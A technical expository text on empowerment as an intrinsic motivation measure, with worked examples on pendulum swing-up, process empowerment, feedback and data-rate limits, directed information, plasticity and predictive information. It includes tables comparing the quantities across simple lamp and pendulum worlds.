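A pendulum one meter long has an exponent of 3.13 per second when it stands upright, so a small tilt doubles about every 0.22 seconds. When it hangs at rest without friction, the exponent is zero. The authors count only differences that the agent's own push can create, and call the result control Lyapunov exponents. If a second upright pendulum without a motor stands beside the first, it adds to the ordinary exponents of the pair but not to the controlled ones. (The paper's formula omits a factor of ½, which doubles the exponents.)

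The capacity for a single push is ½ log₂(1 + ρ²P/σ²). When λ is positive, this capacity divided by t approaches λ/ln 2 as t grows, whatever the energy and the noise. For the upright pendulum, the limit is 4.5 bits per second. The Lyapunov exponent therefore gives the growth rate of capacity only over a long wait, and half a second is too short. If angle and speed both count, the effect of a push grows at an average rate of only 1.9 per second over the first half second, compared with a λ of about 3.1 per second. Over longer waits, the linear approximation breaks down unless the pushes shrink as the wait grows. For example, a push that changes the speed by 0.01 radians per second leaves the pendulum about one radian from the vertical after two seconds, which is too far for the approximation to hold.

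The paper describes its framework as a unified view of several kinds of intrinsic motivation. The versions share a matrix and a method of calculation, but they use different parts of the matrix, so their values differ.

### Swinging up a pendulum

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues tested all three versions on a simulated pendulum with a length of 1 meter and a mass of 1 kilogram. It starts at rest, hanging down, and the agent chooses a torque of at most 1 newton meter (Nm). Gravity exerts up to 9.8 Nm, so the motor cannot lift the pendulum directly and has to swing it back and forth. Raising it to the top takes 19.6 joules, and the motor supplies at most 1 joule per radian of travel.

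The horizon was 0.5 seconds, divided into steps of a millisecond. At each moment the agent took the action that led to the state with the highest value.

| Version | Actions included | States included | Time until upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | All up to the horizon | The last | About 13 s |
| Controlled Lyapunov exponent | The first | The last | About 10 s |
| "Kicked" causal entropic forcing | The first | The whole trajectory | About 10 s |

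In each case the agent first applied full torque, then reduced it to very small values near the top and kept the pendulum there. The paper shows only one trajectory for each version, so the three-second difference may not mean much.

A pendulum's empowerment peaks at the top because pushes have the largest effect there. A small deviation from the uncontrolled path accelerates at (g/l) cos θ times its size, where θ is the angle from upright, so gravity amplifies deviations above the horizontal and counteracts them below it. The amplification is strongest when the pendulum is upright and at rest, because only then does cos θ stay at its maximum of 1 for the whole horizon. A push that changes the speed by 0.1 radians per second then moves the pendulum by 0.073 radians in half a second, compared with 0.032 radians for a hanging pendulum.

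This probably also explains how an agent that looks only half a second ahead can complete a 13-second maneuver. A pendulum with more energy swings higher and spends more of the next half second where deviations grow. Adding energy therefore tends to raise empowerment, so the agent does not need to plan the whole swing.

The agent favors sensitive states, yet it can hold the pendulum still because the varied pushes in the capacity calculation are hypothetical. A tilt lowers empowerment, so at each step the agent applies whatever torque reduces the tilt. This makes its behavior closed-loop even though the calculation is open-loop. The sensitivity that makes an uncorrected pendulum fall also allows a weak motor to correct it in time. When the pendulum is at rest, a torque of 1 Nm can overcome gravity up to a tilt of about 6 degrees.

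### Time steps and other ways of computing the peak

Earlier experiments with the same Gaussian formula had more mixed results. In *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, Salge, Glackin and Polani divided the horizon into three or four long steps and assumed that the pendulum moves in a straight line in its state space during each step. The pendulum balanced at the top, kept swinging or never left the bottom, depending on the energy limit and the step length. For every energy limit they tried, at least one step length led to balancing, so the failures came from the empowerment estimates, not from too low an energy limit.

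With steps of 0.7 seconds, raising the energy limit created a new ridge of high empowerment around the hanging position, and the pendulum stayed there. Salge and colleagues suspected that this reflected a real change in the system, from a motor that needs to build up momentum to one that can reach any position directly. The uneven ice suggests a different explanation, since its three-step matrix has the same form as theirs and also gives the bowl more empowerment at high energy. An exact solution of the pendulum's equations for small movements gives the upright rest position more empowerment than the hanging one at every energy and horizon. The reversal between these two positions therefore comes from the long straight steps. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues avoid the problem by shortening the steps until the estimate settles.

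Jung and colleagues had obtained a similar swing-up in 2011 without linearizing the dynamics. They simulated the outcome of every action sequence, added Gaussian noise, and used random sampling to estimate how much the outcomes overlapped. Their pendulum had the same length and mass but a stronger motor. The agent could apply five different torques of up to 5 Nm, and it considered 125 sequences over 0.6 seconds. It behaved almost like a controller optimized by dynamic programming to reach the top as fast as possible. Torques of 5 Nm are not small, so this result is some evidence that the peak at the top is not an artifact of the linear approximation.

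Sampling takes a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the number of action sequences. It also requires a noise level, which Jung and colleagues chose by trial and error for each task. With too little noise, all outcomes count as distinct and every state has nearly the maximum empowerment, while too much noise makes different outcomes hard to tell apart. The method also does not find arbitrary goals. Jung and colleagues point out that an agent maximizing empowerment would not hold the pendulum at an oblique angle, even if the motor could sustain it.

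### Harder machines and unknown dynamics

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues also balanced a pole on a cart by applying force only to the cart, and a double pendulum by using a motor only at the joint between its two links. The double pendulum result is more surprising because the motor cannot move the pendulum through its state space in arbitrary directions, so an agent might see a better state and have no way to reach it. The pendulum nevertheless ended with both links upright. Jung and colleagues had brought a similar machine into a handstand, but they gave their agent a balancing action that they had designed for that position with standard control theory.

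Empowerment did less well in a later comparison. In *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, Shah and Tiomkin (2026) reran the linear-Gaussian method on four machines and measured the height of the tip or head from 0 (hanging) to 1 (upright). Over the last tenth of the run, the height under empowerment averaged 0.9996 on the cart-pole, but only 0.54 on a double pendulum, 0.34 on a triple pendulum and 0.40 on a planar humanoid that starts hanging by its feet. This double pendulum had its motor at the base, so its result does not contradict the earlier success.

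Shah and Tiomkin instead propose the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents along a planned path as the objective, and it scored above 0.93 on all four machines. Their aim is to find states that are unstable without feedback but manageable with it. A pendulum's upright position is one example. Its open-loop exponent is 3.13 per second, but with some damping and a corrective torque of more than 9.8 Nm per radian of tilt, small deviations die out.

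Their experiment does not isolate the effect of the objective, however, because the new method searched over whole sequences of actions, while the empowerment agent chose greedily, one action at a time. Greedy choice can leave an agent at a local maximum, and on the double pendulum the agent did settle in a suboptimal position. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues had predicted that greedy empowerment was unlikely to control anything as complex as a humanoid robot. The experiment also does not test a difference between the new objective and the controlled exponents. The new objective's formula contains the Jacobians but not the effect of the actions, so it would count an unstable process that the agent can't influence.

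All of these agents knew the equations of motion except one. In a second experiment by Jung and colleagues, the agent learned the pendulum's dynamics from its own experience and favored actions whose results it could not yet predict. It reached steady behavior after 3 episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm that was given an explicit goal, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the state space. Much of this gap may be due to how the agents stored their experience, since RMAX used a grid while the empowerment agent used a regression method that generalizes between neighboring states. Once both had finished learning, RMAX did better at the explicit goal.

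### Process empowerment

When noise is strong, the linear approximation fails, and fixed action sequences no longer give a fair picture of what an agent can do. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) uses the example of a robot on a windy bridge. If the robot follows a script blindfolded, it will probably fall off, but if it can see, it may correct its course after each gust. Open-loop empowerment is calculated over fixed action sequences, so it leaves out these corrections.

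Process empowerment replaces the action sequences with policies that respond to what the agent senses on the way. For actions a₀ to a_T and a final reading S_T₊₁, it is

E = max over feedback policies of I(S_T₊₁; S₁, …, S_T, A₀, …, A_T | s₀)

Without noise, the agent can predict every reading from its actions, so feedback adds nothing and process empowerment equals open-loop empowerment. With noise, it is at least as high. Part of the increase reflects real control, but part comes from the intermediate readings S₁ to S_T, which appear in the formula alongside the actions.

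A variation on the random room shows the problem. Suppose that one of the four lamps lights at random after the first press and then stays lit, whatever the agent does. The agent has no influence and zero open-loop empowerment. But the second reading always matches the first, so two-step process empowerment is 2 bits. If the agent senses the full state, the last state depends only on the state and action just before it. Process empowerment then equals the variety of final states minus the noise of the last step alone, so noise from earlier steps can increase it. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani acknowledge that their measure includes the influence of the intermediate observations. They chose it because they could extend the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to compute it, and they leave a purer version for later work.

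Their tests use small grids designed to bring out the difference. In the first, a narrow bridge with deadly water on both sides leads to a large open area. Open-loop empowerment falls toward the middle of the bridge and then rises again, so an agent that follows it stays on the near side. Process empowerment rises all the way across. This difference in shape matters because it would change what the agent does. The gap between the two averages also widens with the noise, but that is weaker evidence, since the intermediate readings alone could widen it.

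The second test is a hallway with a horseshoe-shaped obstacle. A fixed plan moves the agent right at every step, which would trap it in the horseshoe. At some steps, an action that raises three-step empowerment replaces the planned one. Without noise, both kinds of empowerment guide the agent around the obstacle. When 20 percent of the moves are random, only process empowerment does. In the third test, the agent follows a plan around a racetrack, but the plan steers it off the track in a few places. When 25 percent of the moves are random, open-loop empowerment almost always fails to prevent a crash, while process empowerment usually keeps the agent on the track.

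These results support using process empowerment as a safety margin around a plan made for calmer conditions, but they come from sample paths on small grids, and the paper reports no success rates. The algorithm so far handles only discrete worlds, so nobody has yet tried process empowerment on the pendulum.

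## Does empowerment account for feedback and limited sensing?

Standard empowerment leaves out the corrections an agent makes in response to what it senses. An agent can therefore have perfect control over something and still have zero empowerment.

### A lamp that needs watching

A fifth room has one lamp, one button and a warning light. Pressing the button flips the lamp between on and off. When the warning light is lit, the lamp also flips on its own, so a press cancels the change. After every step, a fair coin toss determines whether the warning light will be lit for the next one. The agent sees both the lamp and the warning light.

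This agent can keep the lamp on forever by pressing the button exactly when the warning light is lit. Its one-step empowerment is 1 bit, because it knows the current state of the warning light. Its two-step empowerment is zero, because it must fix both actions before the second coin toss, and the lamp is then equally likely to end up on or off whatever the plan. Empowerment is also zero for every longer horizon. If the warning light comes on only one time in ten, open-loop empowerment is 0.531 bits for two steps and 0.013 bits for ten, but the agent can still keep the lamp on with certainty by using feedback.

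The problem disappears if the input to the channel is a rule instead of a list of actions. The agent can choose between "finish with the lamp on" and "finish with the lamp off". Both rules always work, so the capacity from rules to final readings is 1 bit at every horizon. The drawback is that three steps allow only eight action sequences, but about two million rules that specify whether to press after each possible history of the two lights.

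### What a measurement is worth

Touchette and Lloyd asked how much a sensor can help a controller reduce uncertainty about the state of a system. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, they proved that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Here ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy that a controller with a sensor achieves in one action, ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without sensing, and I(X;C) is the information that the controller C has gathered about the state X. Each bit the controller gathers allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

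The proof starts with the measurement, which leaves the controller with an average uncertainty of H(X) − I(X;C). The controller then acts without learning anything more, as an open-loop controller would, so its action can remove at most ΔH_open. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explains that ΔH_open has to be the maximum over all starting distributions, because the measurement changes the distribution the controller acts on.

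Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and a button flips it. Without looking, the agent can't reduce the uncertainty, since flipping an unknown lamp leaves it unknown. A sensor that is wrong one time in ten gives the agent 0.531 bits of information about the lamp. If the agent flips the lamp whenever the sensor reads "off", the lamp ends up on nine times in ten, and the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. This reduction of 0.531 bits equals the limit.

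The table compares this lamp with two others. All values are for one step and in bits.

| Lamp | Empowerment if the agent knows the lamp's state | Empowerment if it does not | Entropy reduction without sensing | Entropy reduction with a perfect sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button for on, one for off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One button that flips the lamp | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always goes out, whatever the agent does | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

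The last lamp's uncertainty vanishes although the agent has no influence over it, which shows why the bound is not about empowerment. Entropy reduction measures how certain an outcome becomes, while empowerment measures how much choice the agent has over it. They are related only in that both require actions with reliable effects, and entropy reduction does not require even that when the outcome becomes certain whatever the agent does.

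The inequality covers a single action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions a similar result for the physical entropy of a system under repeated actions. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Touchette and Lloyd also redefined controllability and observability using conditional entropies, and Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to other convex cost functions.

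### How much a controller needs to know

In the warning room, the coin adds one bit of uncertainty per step, and the agent has to read one bit per step to remove it. An unstable system amplifies uncertainty even without a coin. Take a system with a single state variable that follows the rule

x' = 3x + u

Suppose a sensor measures x exactly but can send the controller only a limited number of bits per step. The controller can stabilize this system only if it receives more than log₂ 3 (about 1.585) bits per step. This follows from the data-rate theorem, which control theorists established around 2000.

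A counting argument shows why. If the controller knows that x lies in an interval of width w, a message of R bits can narrow the interval to width w/2^R. The system then triples the width. The input u can shift the interval but can't shrink it, so the uncertainty decreases only if 2^R is greater than 3.

For example, suppose a disturbance of up to half a unit in either direction also acts on x at each step. With 2 bits, the sensor can divide the range from −2 to 2 into four parts of width 1 and report which one contains x. That part grows to width 3, the controller centers it on zero, and the disturbance widens it to 4, so x is again between −2 and 2. With only three possible messages, the range widens by one unit per step, and with two it grows by more than half each time. In a system with several variables, the threshold is the sum of log₂|λ| over all eigenvalues λ of the matrix A with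 magnitude above 1.

The same logarithm appears in the system's empowerment. With an energy of 10 and sensor noise of variance 1, empowerment is 1.73 bits for one step, 3.33 for two and 4.92 for three. Each further step adds about 1.585 bits because the effect of an early push triples at every step, just as an error does. For the upright pendulum of the previous section, the data-rate threshold is 4.5 bits per second, and the capacity of a single push grows at the same rate in the long run.

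However, this match concerns only growth rates, and it depends on where the noise is. If the sensor is perfect and the noise disturbs the input instead, empowerment is 1.73 bits at every horizon, while stabilization still requires more than 1.585 bits per step. Open-loop empowerment also doesn't depend on the link from sensor to controller, so it stays the same even if the link carries only 1 bit per step and the controller can no longer stabilize the system. The stable system x' = ½x + u settles without any sensing, but its empowerment never exceeds 1.92 bits. An agent that chose between the two systems by their three-step empowerment would choose the unstable one, which it can't stabilize.

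Research on control with limited communication, such as a 2004 paper by Tatikonda and Mitter, concerns the least information that must pass from the sensor to the controller to meet an objective. Empowerment measures the most information that can pass from the controller to the state. Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby describe these two problems as complementary halves of the loop between perception and action, but a bound on one channel is not a bound on the other.

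### Sensors that miss part of the state

A limited sensor does reduce empowerment in another way, by making some outcomes indistinguishable. Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby call the resulting quantity control capacity under partial observation. In their model, the sensor reports y = Cx plus noise, where the matrix C determines which parts of the state x the sensor picks up. The controller still fixes its whole input signal in advance, so sensor readings never guide its actions.

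For the puck on flat ice, with an energy of 10 and a noise variance of 1, the values are as follows.

| Sensor | Two-step empowerment | Three-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Position and velocity | 2.70 bits | 3.79 bits |
| Position only | 1.73 bits | 2.84 bits |
| Velocity only | 2.20 bits | 2.48 bits |

A feedback controller would usually work better with the position sensor, because two position readings also reveal the velocity, whereas velocity readings never reveal where the puck started. In control theory terms, the puck is observable only with the position sensor. Two-step empowerment is nevertheless higher with the velocity sensor, because it counts only what a single final reading can distinguish.

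Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby also looked for a natural value for the horizon, which is a free parameter in most work on empowerment. They simulated three stable systems with time constants of 3, 1.3 and 0.6 seconds (the time constant measures how quickly a system responds to an input and how quickly the effect fades). In all three, capacity rose with the horizon, peaked and then fell, and the peak came earlier in faster systems. Capacity falls because the effect of the input levels off while the sensor's noise variance is assumed to keep growing with the length of the trial, as if the sensor were drifting out of calibration. This assumption is unusual. If the noise variance is constant, a longer horizon never lowers the capacity, so there is no peak that could set the horizon.

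### Controllability and observability as duals

A system is observable if its sensor readings can reveal which state it started in. Kalman showed that observability is the dual of controllability. A system with dynamics A and input matrix B is controllable exactly when the system with dynamics Aᵀ and sensor matrix Bᵀ is observable, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Any theorem about one property therefore yields a theorem about the other.

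Linear empowerment has a counterpart to this duality. The matrix M maps the agent's inputs to the final state, and empowerment depends only on the singular values of M. In the dual system, Mᵀ maps the starting state to the list of sensor readings. M and Mᵀ have the same nonzero singular values, so with the same noise and energy limit, empowerment in the original system equals the maximum information that the sensor readings in the dual system can provide about its starting state.

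The dual of a puck that the agent pushes is an unpushed puck whose position a sensor reports. Two pushes can convey at most 2.70 bits to the first puck's final state, and two position readings can convey at most 2.70 bits about the second puck's starting position and velocity. This equality requires linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. Because it compares two different systems, it doesn't show that an agent with much influence on its world also learns much from it.

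### Directed information

To compare both directions of influence within one loop, we need a measure that can separate them. Ordinary mutual information can't, since it is symmetric. When actions and observations depend on each other, it lumps together what the agent does to the world and what the world does to the agent. In 1990 the information theorist James Massey proposed directed information, which for actions A and observations O is

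I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how much the actions so far help to predict the next observation when the earlier observations are already known. This corrects the problem with process empowerment described in the previous section. For the lamp that lights at random and then stays lit, directed information is zero because the earlier observation already predicts the later one.

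In 2011 Philippe Capdepuy defined closed-loop empowerment as the largest directed information from actions to observations that any feedback policy achieves. Over ten steps in the warning room it is 10 bits, while standard open-loop empowerment is zero. They differ because Capdepuy's measure counts all the observations along the way, while standard empowerment counts only the last. Feedback isn't needed to reach 10 bits. An agent that presses at random without looking also achieves this, since anyone who watches the two lights can work out every press afterward.

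Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) extend directed information to arbitrary time windows in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. They state that their definition reduces to standard empowerment when the agent is open-loop and the observation window contains only the last step. This does not hold in general, because their formula still treats the earlier observations as known. In the warning room, their definition gives 1 bit, while standard empowerment gives zero. On the open grid of the first section, it gives at most 2.32 bits for five steps, compared with 5.93 for standard empowerment, because the first four positions already reveal all but the last move.

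### Plasticity and the limit on two-way influence

Abel and colleagues define an agent's plasticity as the directed information from its observations to its actions. An agent that ignores its observations has zero plasticity. The definition treats agent and environment alike, so an agent's plasticity equals, by definition, the environment's empowerment over the agent. If two people play poker, for example, one player's influence on the other equals the other's responsiveness to the first.

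The more substantial result is a limit on the sum. For one agent in one environment, over n actions and n observations, Abel and colleagues prove that

I(A → O) + I(O → A) ≤ n log₂ k

where k is the number of possible actions or the number of possible observations, whichever is smaller. The proof starts from a conservation law that Massey and Massey published in 2005: the two directed informations add up exactly to the mutual information between the whole sequence of actions and the whole sequence of observations. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either sequence, and a sequence of n symbols with k possible values has an entropy of at most n log₂ k. The bound is tight. For example, an agent that copies a random signal from its environment uses up the whole sum with plasticity alone. (For windows of unequal length, the published formula pairs the number of actions with the length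 of the observation window and vice versa, so it is correct only after a swap.)

An agent in the warning room has two possible actions at each step, so the limit over ten steps is 10 bits. The table shows four agents that know the state of both lights at the start.

| Agent | From actions to observations | From observations to actions |
|---|---|---|
| Presses at random without looking | 10 bits | 0 bits |
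| Keeps the lamp on | 0 bits | 9 bits |
| Tosses a coin once to choose on or off, then keeps the lamp that way | 1 bit | 9 bits |
| Tosses a coin at every step and sets the lamp to match | 10 bits | 0 bits |

Directed information measures the variety that an agent introduces, and good regulation introduces none. An agent that keeps the lamp on therefore has no influence by this measure, even though the lamp would flip at random without the agent. The warning light determines each press, so someone who has seen the lights learns nothing more from the presses.

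The agent in the last row has to look at both lights before every press to make the lamp match its coin. Yet its plasticity is zero, because it presses equally often whatever the lights show. Without knowing its coin tosses, an observer could not tell it from an agent that ignores the lights.

The theorem limits how much information a press can carry, but it doesn't force an agent to choose between influencing the world and responding to it in the everyday sense. With two possible actions, a press carries at most one bit, which can come from the agent's own choice, the environment, or a mixture of the two. A larger set of actions and observations raises the limit, and an agent can also be responsive at some times and influential at others. The limit applies to what one agent actually does, so a single situation can still offer both high potential empowerment and high potential plasticity.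 Abel and colleagues advise designers to balance the two, because an agent needs enough plasticity to adapt and enough empowerment to steer. This is sensible advice, but the lamp keeper example shows that an agent with a low score for influence can still steer well.

Plasticity also fails to capture some learning. In a deterministic environment, every agent has zero plasticity because its own past actions determine everything it observes. A mouse that learns its way through a fixed maze would therefore score zero. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem puzzling and suggest instead measuring how observations affect the agent's memory or beliefs.

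In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) built agents that maximize a step-by-step version of plasticity and proved that such an agent never needs to randomize. If the states it observes determine all its actions, the directed information from actions to observations is zero, as it is for the lamp keeper. In their smallest test, a world with two states and two actions, the agent reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment.

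In a larger test, the agent could cross a bridge into a room where it could move freely or one where every action took it to a random cell. It headed for the random room, where an agent has no empowerment. The four test rooms of the first section show the same reversal. The highest possible plasticity per step is 0 bits in the switch room, 0.469 in the noisy switch room, 1 in the random room and 0 in the dead room. Each figure equals the uncertainty about the lamp that remains once the press is known, except in the random room, where that uncertainty is 2 bits but a choice between two buttons can carry at most 1.

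## How does empowerment differ from predictive information?

Predictive information measures how much information the past of a process provides about its future. Its definition doesn't involve actions, so a lamp that nobody can control may still have it. But if an agent sees the whole state of its world, an exact equation relates predictive information to the influence the agent exerts. Empowerment is the upper limit of that influence.

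### The past and the future of a process

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define predictive information as the mutual information between the past and the future of a time series. If the statistics of the process don't change over time, this equals

I(past; future) = H(T) + H(T′) − H(T + T′)

where H(T) is the entropy of a stretch of T readings. Ten tosses of a fair coin have an entropy of 10 bits and twenty tosses have 20, so ten tosses tell nothing about the next ten. For a lamp that alternates between on and off, a stretch of any length has an entropy of 1 bit, because the only uncertainty is whether it begins with on or off. Its predictive information is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

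Predictive information can grow with the length of the past if there is something to learn. Suppose a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely. One toss carries 0.28 bits about all future tosses, a hundred carry about 2.7 bits, and four hundred carry about 3.7. Bialek and colleagues show that predictive information always grows more slowly than the length of the past. The growth is logarithmic when the process has a finite number of unknown parameters, as the coin does. They also simulated three chains of a billion tiny magnets. Predictive information stayed constant in a chain where each magnet interacted only with its neighbors at a fixed strength. It grew logarithmically when that strength changed from one long stretch to the next, and faster when distant magnets interacted too.

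Empowerment has no such limit on its growth. In the unstable system x' = 3x + u from the previous section, it rises by about 1.585 bits with every step added to the horizon. But an agent that only watches the biased coin has zero empowerment, however many tosses it has seen. Also, unlike empowerment, predictive information is symmetric in time. The past carries as much information about the future as the future does about the past, so a recording played backward has the same value. Empowerment always measures how much actions can influence later readings.

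### Two successive readings

*Predictive information and explorative behavior of autonomous robots* (2008) applied the idea to what a robot senses. In most applications it is impossible to calculate the information between an entire past and an entire future, so Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, use only the present reading S and the next one, S′:

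I(S;S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|S)

They call the two parts of this formula diversity and compliance. Diversity is greatest when the agent senses every possible value equally often, and compliance is greatest when the present reading determines the next. An agent that maximizes predictive information needs both, so *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (2013) predicts that such a robot will behave in varied ways without becoming chaotic. The dead room of the first section has no diversity. The random room has as much diversity as four lamps allow, but the present lamp doesn't help predict the next one. Predictive information is zero in both rooms, as is empowerment.

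One-step predictive information equals full predictive information only if the present reading contains all the information the past holds about the future. Otherwise it is lower. Suppose an agent in the switch room presses the first button twice, then the second button twice, and keeps repeating this four-press pattern. After lamp 1, the next lamp is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the same is true after lamp 2, so one-step predictive information is zero. But someone who has seen the last two lamps knows the agent's exact place in the pattern, so full predictive information is 2 bits. Longer patterns can raise full predictive information without limit, while empowerment in the switch room stays at 1 bit.

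Predictive information and empowerment match more closely in the test rooms when predictive information is measured between two successive readings. If the agent always presses the button of the unlit lamp, one-step predictive information is 1 bit in the switch room and 0.531 bits in the noisy switch room, which equals the empowerment of each room. No policy can give a higher value, because the current lamp affects the next one only through the agent's choice of button. The current lamp therefore carries no more information about the next lamp than the button press does, and the press carries at most the channel capacity, which is the empowerment. One-step predictive information can't exceed one-step empowerment in any world where the next reading depends only on the latest action.

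This bound fails when the world changes independently of the agent's actions. Suppose lamps 1 and 2 in a room light alternately whatever the agent does. The lamp that is lit now determines which one lights next, so predictive information is 1 bit, but empowerment is zero.

### An exact equation

To connect the two quantities in general, consider everything that the present state S and the action A together tell about the next state S′. This is H(S′) − H(S′|S,A). Subtracting and adding H(S′|S) splits it in two:

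H(S′) − H(S′|S,A) = [H(S′) − H(S′|S)] + [H(S′|S) − H(S′|S,A)]

In terms of mutual information, this is

I(S,A;S′) = I(S;S′) + I(A;S′|S)

This is the chain rule for mutual information. The term I(S;S′) is one-step predictive information under the agent's current policy. The term I(A;S′|S) is the information the action adds about the next state, given the present state. We can call it the exerted influence.

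Exerted influence is an average over the states that the agent visits. In each state s, it is the mutual information between action and next state for the particular mixture of actions that the policy uses there. One-step empowerment E₁(s) is the maximum over all mixtures, so

I(A;S′|S) ≤ Σ p(s) E₁(s)

where p(s) is how often the agent is in state s. The two sides are equal only if the policy uses a capacity-achieving mixture in every state it visits. Exerted influence is thus a one-step form of what Ji and colleagues call effective empowerment.

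The chain rule holds for any three random variables, but the bound holds only if the world is fully observed. If S leaves out something that affects both the action and the next state, such as the clouds in the umbrella example, I(A;S′|S) can reflect correlation rather than the action's influence.

Even an agent that maximizes exerted influence may not reach the bound. Lucas and Precup describe a 2019 method by Leibfried and colleagues that can reward an agent at each step with exactly I(A;S′|S). In their own two-state example, actions have an effect in only one state, where one action keeps the agent there and the other makes it leave. Choosing the two actions with equal probability in that state would exert 1 bit of influence. The policy with the most long-run influence instead stays with probability 2/3. This exerts slightly less influence, 0.918 bits, but the agent spends more time in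 the state where its actions have an effect.

### The trade-off without noise

In a deterministic world, the state and the action together determine the next state, so H(S′|S,A) is zero and the equation becomes

I(S;S′) + I(A;S′|S) = H(S′)

If the variety of states H(S′) is fixed, predictive information can increase only if exerted influence decreases. In the switch room, an agent that presses at random has 0 bits of predictive information and exerts 1 bit of influence. An agent that changes buttons nine times in ten has 0.531 bits of predictive information and exerts 0.469 bits of influence. An agent that always alternates has 1 bit of predictive information and exerts no influence, because anyone who sees the current lamp knows the next press. For an agent that always presses the same button, both quantities are 0 because H(S′) is 0. Empowerment is 1 bit in all four cases.

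The same trade-off helps explain why, on the Ising lattice of the first section, predictive information favors weakly coupled magnets and empowerment favors strongly coupled ones. Chen and Prokopenko simulated the lattice with the Glauber and Metropolis rules, two standard ways of deciding whether a magnet flips. Under the Glauber rule, predictive information peaked near the critical coupling strength, where large-scale order begins to appear. Under the Metropolis rule, it peaked as the coupling approached zero. The choice of rule didn't affect empowerment.

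When there is almost no coupling, the four neighbors point up or down independently, and the energy that a site senses has an entropy of 2.031 bits. Under the Metropolis rule, the chosen site always flips, which reverses the sign of its energy. The next reading is therefore perfectly predictable, so predictive information is 2.031 bits and exerted influence is zero. Under the Glauber rule, the site flips half the time, and the same total splits into 1.406 bits of predictive information and 0.625 bits of exerted influence. Average empowerment is 0.625 bits under both rules. The flip rule acts as a policy, while empowerment depends only on the arrangement of the neighbors, which has the same distribution under both rules. When the coupling is strong, nearly all magnets stay aligned. Each site then senses almost the same energy all the time, so it has hardly any predictive information, but a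 flip would clearly change that energy, so it has nearly 1 bit of empowerment.

### Who produces the regularity?

Predictive information doesn't distinguish regular patterns that come from the agent from those that come from the world. In *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop*, Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh (2015) split I(S,A;S′), the information that the present state S and the action A together provide about the next state S′, into four parts: information available only from the state, only from the action, from either one, and only from the two together, which they call synergistic. Predictive information is what only the state provides plus what either provides. Exerted influence is what only the action provides plus the synergistic part.

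Four simple cases isolate these parts. In each, the current state and the press together determine the lamp's next state, which has an entropy of 1 bit. In the last row, a single button flips the lamp between on and off, as in the previous section, and the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to press it.

| World and policy | Where the 1 bit is available | Predictive information | Exerted influence | Empowerment |
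|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch room, random presses | Press only | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Switch room, alternating presses | Either lamp or press | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Lamps that alternate by themselves, random presses | Lamp only | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Lamp that a button flips, random presses | Lamp and press together | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The alternating agent and the self-alternating lamps produce the same sequence of readings, so every quantity calculated from readings alone is the same for both. Empowerment differs between them because it depends on what would happen if the agent pressed something else.

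*Quantifying Morphological Computation* (Zahedi and Ay, 2013) confuses exerted influence with empowerment. Morphological computation is the part of a robot's behavior that comes from its body and surroundings rather than its controller. A standard example is a two-legged machine that walks down a slope without a motor or computer. The paper proposes measuring morphological computation as 1 minus I(A;S′|S), with the information scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and concludes that maximizing it minimizes empowerment. But maximizing it minimizes only the exerted influence. The alternating agent in the switch room gets the highest possible score even though its empowerment is also at the maximum.

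That score is odd, since the press alone determines the lamp. Zahedi and Ay's second measure, based on the information the present state adds once the action is known, is zero for the alternating agent. Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh developed their finer division to settle such disagreements, and they propose using only the information that the state alone provides. This also gives zero for the alternating agent and the full bit for the self-alternating lamps.

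*Information theoretic approach to interactive learning* (Still, 2007) instead proposes maximizing both terms of the equation together. The learner maximizes the information that its internal state and action jointly carry about the future, minus penalties for the complexity of its model and its policy. The complexity of a policy is the mutual information between the agent's history and its actions. In the switch room, random and alternating presses both give 1 bit of joint information, but alternating presses also carry 1 bit about the history, while random presses carry none. Any positive penalty on policy complexity therefore favors random presses, whereas maximizing predictive information favors alternating ones.

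### A system that the agent can steady or unsettle

The trade-off in deterministic worlds does not extend to every noisy one. Consider a system with a single state variable that follows the rule

x' = 0.9x + u + noise

where the noise has variance 1, the agent sees x exactly, and the average energy of the input u is at most 10. If the input is a fixed multiple of x, the rule becomes x' = kx + noise for some number k. As long as k lies between −1 and 1, the variance of x settles at 1/(1 − k²), and predictive information is

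I(x;x') = −½ log₂(1 − k²)

The table compares four policies.

| Input | Predictive information | Exerted influence | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | 1.20 bits | 0 bits | 1.73 bits |
| u = −0.9x | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1.73 bits |
| u = 0.09x | 2.83 bits | 0 bits | 1.73 bits |
| Random pushes with variance 10 | 1.20 bits | 1.73 bits | 1.73 bits |

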